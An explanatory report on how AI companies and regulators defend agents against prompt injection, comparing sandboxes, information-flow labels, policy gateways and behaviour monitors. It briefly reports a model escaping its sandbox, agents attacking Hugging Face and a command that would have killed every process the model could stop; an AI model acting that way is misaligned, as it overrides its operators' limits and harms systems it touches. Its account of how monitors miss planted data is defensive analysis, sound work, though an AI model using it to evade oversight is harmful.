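OpenAI offers a secure-design defence for ChatGPT, an optional restriction called Lockdown Mode. It limits browsing to stored pages and switches off features that could carry data to an attacker, including agent mode. OpenAI introduced it for large organisations in February 2026 (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026), and personal accounts began to get it in June.

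Willison (2026) approves of the mechanism because it removes the third part of his lethal trifecta without relying on a model. He also infers from its existence that ChatGPT's normal settings don't robustly protect against determined attempts to steal data. Although OpenAI considers the mode unnecessary for most users, his inference seems fair, because nobody would need to give up agent mode for this protection if the normal settings already offered it.

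OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* explains that the feature does not automatically disable every connected app in company-managed workspaces. If an administrator leaves an app with permission to write to a public place, data can escape through it. The feature also does not affect network access in Codex.

OpenAI released its Atlas browser in October 2025 with some fixed limits. The browser's agent could not run code, download files or use saved passwords, according to OpenAI's help page, quoted by Willison. Users could also choose a logged-out mode, in which a deceived agent would have no access to their accounts. Fortune (2025) describes two other measures from OpenAI's security chief: systems for detecting and blocking attack campaigns, which is behaviour monitoring, and Watch Mode, which was meant to keep the user attentive while the agent worked on sensitive sites. OpenAI later retrained the browser's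 model against newly discovered injections, which makes it harder to deceive but doesn't limit what it can do once deceived.

#### Monitoring whole sessions

A reviewer that sees one action at a time can miss a plan spread over many harmless-looking steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it for the user to inspect. OpenAI built the monitor for internal use after a model got around its sandbox.

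OpenAI tested the monitor and its other new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. One of these misses was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out. OpenAI's account gives no detection or false-alarm rates. OpenAI published it on 20 July, the day it traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

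### Microsoft ships FIDES as an experiment

Microsoft has gone furthest in turning research on information-flow labels into a product. FIDES has been part of Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents, since version 1.3.0 of the core Python package. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes it as experimental, and developers have to switch it on. When enabled, FIDES also hides untrusted text from the main model by default and passes it to a second model that has no tools, as in Willison's dual-LLM pattern.

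Developers must still label the tools. Unlabelled tools are treated as trusted by default, which Microsoft lists as a current limitation, and it has asked developers whether a stricter default would suit them. Microsoft also says, without giving figures, that most agents in production rely on either a defensive prompt or a hand-written list of permitted actions. Its general advice for the framework leaves developers to validate inputs and configure tools.

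Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub have also put label checks into Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in the terminal. According to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, users have to enable them with the `FIDES_IFC` setting. The checks cover selected tools for working with GitHub and don't yet support other MCP servers. If the agent has read both a stranger's public bug report and a private project, the checks can stop it from posting the private material in public.

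GitHub text is labelled untrusted if it comes from a public project and trusted if it comes from a private one. This is a sensible starting point, though it would mislabel a customer's email as trusted if an employee pasted it into a private project. Microsoft has released a gateway for trying out more detailed labels.

GitHub has also added more conventional limits. GitHub (2026) announced in September that administrators could centrally control the Copilot sandbox in JetBrains code editors, including which files and networks the agent could use. These settings override the developer's own. The feature was in public preview, and developers saw the sandbox settings only if their organisation had turned on preview features or set a policy for the sandbox.

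### Google, Meta and Amazon

In December 2025, Google announced protections built into Chrome's agent. One limits which websites the agent may read or act on during a task. Another is a second model that reviews each proposed action and can veto it. This model receives a description of the action but not the web page, so an attacker has less opportunity to give it instructions directly. Google said the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired this design. Chrome also asks the user to confirm purchases and other sensitive steps, and a classifier screens pages for injections.

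The limit on websites is close to deterministic enforcement once the browser has decided which sites are relevant to the task. The reviewer and the classifier are forms of behaviour monitoring, which is generally vulnerable to planted false data.

Meta released LlamaFirewall as free software in 2025. It combines a scanner for insecure code with Llama Prompt Guard 2 and AlignmentCheck, the two detectors that Choi and colleagues tested against planted data. It mostly monitors behaviour, and developers have to add it to their own agents. Meta's other main contribution, the Rule of Two, is design advice with no software to enforce it.

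Amazon Web Services sells the most direct commercial version of deterministic enforcement. In December 2025, it announced policy checks for its AgentCore service. A gateway compares each tool call with rules written in the Cedar policy language before passing it on. Customers have to write the rules, connect them to the gateway and choose whether to enforce them or only log the results.

Help Net Security summarises guidance by Rittenhouse and Johnson, who say the most critical pattern for securing agents is to refuse any tool call that no rule permits. Rittenhouse might have been expected to put detection first, because his responsibilities at AWS include GuardDuty, a threat-detection service. But AWS also developed Cedar, one of the two rule systems the guidance recommends.

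The table sorts these measures by type. "Built in" means that users get the measure along with the agent.

| Company | Measure | Type | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Auto mode in Claude Code | Behaviour monitoring | On for most interactive sessions |
| Anthropic | Claude Code sandbox | Secure design | Off |
| OpenAI | Codex sandbox with no network access | Secure design | On |
| OpenAI | Auto-review in Codex | Behaviour monitoring | Off |
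| OpenAI | Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT | Secure design | Off |
| OpenAI | Monitor of whole sessions | Behaviour monitoring | Described for internal use |
| Google | Limits on websites for Chrome's agent | Mostly deterministic enforcement | Built in |
| Google | Review of Chrome's actions by a second model | Behaviour monitoring | Built in |
| Microsoft | FIDES in Agent Framework | Deterministic enforcement, with a dual-LLM design | Off; experimental |
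| Microsoft and GitHub | Label checks in Copilot CLI | Deterministic enforcement | Off; experimental |
| Meta | LlamaFirewall | Mostly behaviour monitoring | Developers add it |
| Amazon | Policy checks in AgentCore | Deterministic enforcement | Customers write and connect the rules |

### Is it still true that no major coding agent uses CaMeL?

In the version of his August 2026 article that SC Media published, McKerchar names Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI, and says that no mainstream harness had adopted CaMeL, the dual-LLM pattern or the six related design patterns. He adds that most harnesses come with some kind of sandbox, but that it is usually off by default.

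The first part still appears to be right, although Copilot CLI does have experimental information-flow control. Its label checks predate his article and have the same aim as CaMeL's tags, but they attach one label to everything the agent has read so far, and the same model still reads the untrusted text and chooses the actions. Copilot CLI therefore hasn't adopted CaMeL or the dual-LLM pattern. Microsoft's Agent Framework does support the dual-LLM pattern, but it is a toolkit, and developers can build an agent with it and leave FIDES off.

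Under Claude Code's newer defaults, including auto mode, the model that plans the work still reads web pages and files itself. A separate detector may add a warning when a page appears to contain an injection, but it doesn't keep the page from that model. Codex also reads untrusted search results, and OpenAI warns that it could follow instructions injected into them.

McKerchar says sandboxes are "often optional" and "off by default for most" harnesses. They are off by default in Claude Code and in OpenClaw, another agent he examines, but on by default in Codex. He leaves Codex off his list of harnesses, although he recommends its cloud version as a safer place to run an agent. "Often optional" is therefore accurate, but whether "off by default for most" is accurate depends on which products are counted. A company that uses Codex has a useful limit from the first day, while one that uses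 Claude Code has to check its settings.

### Having a policy, owning a tool and blocking an action

Surveys of AI security often count different things as adoption. A company may have a written policy on agents but no software to enforce it, or it may have the software but set it only to record what happens. Neither arrangement would stop the email assistant from sending the budget to an outsider.

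The best-known figures are about policy. Help Net Security reports that McKinsey put AI adoption at 80% of organisations and AI governance at 10%. The report doesn't give the sample or the question asked, so it is unclear what counted as governance. Even if the 10% figure is accurate, it shows only how many companies had decided how to manage AI, which is little evidence of how many could block a tool call.

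IBM's 2025 study of data breaches has a clearer sample: 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. The Ponemon Institute carried it out for IBM, which sells security products. About 13% of the organisations reported a breach involving an AI model or application, and 97% of that group, or roughly 76 organisations, lacked proper access controls for AI. The result fits the argument for secure design, but the study gives no equivalent figure for companies whose AI systems had not been breached. IBM also found that breaches cost $670,000 more on average where staff made heavy use of unapproved AI. The unapproved AI may not be the cause, because larger or less organised companies may have both more of it and more expensive breaches.

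The 2025 AI Agent Index is more independent, since academic researchers compiled it. They examined 30 prominent agents, relying mainly on information the developers had made public. They found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about external testing for 23. The index measures disclosure, so an agent with excellent protection could score badly if its developer published little about it. But customers choosing between agents lack the same information, and for most of these products they would have to trust the developer's claims about safety.

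Anthropic's data on Claude Code comes closest to showing what happens in use. Of the users, 62% had at some time skipped permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some commands in advance. Many of those rules covered whole programming languages, and an agent allowed to run any Python program can do practically anything the user can.

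A company could have had a policy requiring approval and a tool that asked for it, while many of its developers had turned the approval prompts off. Auto mode partly fixes this by ignoring the broadest of the rules that skip approval while it is running. The figures come from Anthropic's users, who are mostly programmers, so office staff with an email assistant may behave differently.

Suppliers' announcements about deterministic rules mostly describe features that customers can turn on. They rarely report how many customers have done so, or how many of those use the features for more than logging. Published figures on how often the rules block actions in production would help settle how widely companies use them.

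### Why monitoring is easier to buy

Established security companies spent much of 2025 buying start-ups that protect AI applications while they run. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, SentinelOne bought Prompt Security, and Check Point bought Lakera. CrowdStrike bought Pangea, F5 bought CalypsoAI, and Cato Networks bought Aim Security, whose researchers had found EchoLeak. Snyk bought Invariant Labs, which had demonstrated the WhatsApp attack. Most of these start-ups sold some combination of injection detectors, data filters and tools for testing models.

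In 2026, some deals involved products closer to secure design than those in earlier deals. In January, CrowdStrike agreed to buy SGNL, whose software decides whether a person or program should have access to a system at a given moment. In March, OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, whose software tests AI applications for weaknesses before release. Acquisitions show what large companies expect to sell, but not how well the products work.

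Monitoring suits this market because suppliers can add it to existing applications. A detector at the gateway can read prompts and tool calls with little information about the customer's business, so a supplier can sell the same detector to thousands of companies. Anthropic was able to change the default for subscribers within a week of announcing it, and stopped charging them for the extra model use.

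Setting up rules and labels requires local knowledge. To connect a new MCP server to Microsoft's labelling gateway, a developer has to define the format of each tool's results, write a function that passes labels from the tool's inputs to its results, and choose or write a policy for the tool. A company with 40 tools would have to prepare 120 of these items and revisit them when the tools changed. Somebody also has to know that the finance folder is confidential and which customers may receive a contract, and no outside supplier can know this in advance.

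MCP lets a tool's developer mark it as read-only or destructive, and Microsoft suggests deriving basic rules from those marks, such as always asking a person before a destructive call. This saves work but requires trusting whoever wrote the marks, which is a poor idea when the supplier is unknown. Kravchenko and colleagues designed APPA so that a company could add it gradually, without labelling every tool first.

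A redesign can also remove features that people already use. Lockdown Mode disables agent mode, and users will complain immediately if their email assistant can no longer write to clients. A detector's mistakes are spread across many users and are harder to notice, particularly when it misses an attack. A manager who has to show progress this quarter therefore has good reasons to buy monitoring first, even if rules for a few dangerous actions would reduce the risk more.

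For secure design, McKerchar recommends tools that let the agent choose an operation but keep the password and the network request in a separate process. According to SC Media's version of his article, he could find no single project that provided this in full. A company can build such a tool from existing parts, but that takes engineers and time, while a detector usually takes a contract and a change to the network settings.

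### What public bodies ask for

Official guidance on agents mostly asks for both approaches and gives priority to design. Almost none of it is binding on private companies.

David C's piece for the UK National Cyber Security Centre is the clearest about which approach comes first. It puts limits on what a deceived model can do ahead of logging and monitoring, though the advice is voluntary.

CISA and its partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued joint guidance on agents in 2026. They advise companies to begin with low-risk tasks, give each agent narrow privileges, keep people responsible for important actions and monitor the agent continuously. The guidance is also voluntary and covers both approaches.

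The US standards agency, NIST, is at an earlier stage. In January 2026 it asked industry for evidence on how to secure AI agents, including how to restrict and monitor their access, and in February it began an initiative on agent standards. It is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems. The catalogue is optional for companies, but US federal agencies have to use it, so the adapted controls could eventually reach suppliers through government contracts.

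OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, has no legal authority either. As Help Net Security notes, it ranks prompt injection as the top risk for LLM applications. The same list includes "excessive agency", which means giving an application more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs. The main remedy for this risk is design. In December 2025, OWASP published a separate list for agents, which covers hijacked goals, misused tools and poisoned memory, and recommends monitoring alongside tighter limits.

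The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which came into force on 10 December 2024, sets binding rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. They include two design requirements, a secure default configuration and a small attack surface, and a requirement to record and monitor relevant activity within the product.

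The Act was not written with prompt injection in mind. It probably covers a coding agent that people install on their computers, but may not cover an assistant that exists only as a website. Manufacturers have to handle vulnerabilities without delay, but it isn't clear what regulators will expect when no patch can fully remove the weakness. The requirement for secure defaults could have a more immediate effect. From December 2027, a company that sells an installed agent in the EU with its sandbox off by default may have to explain why its risk assessment justifies that choice.
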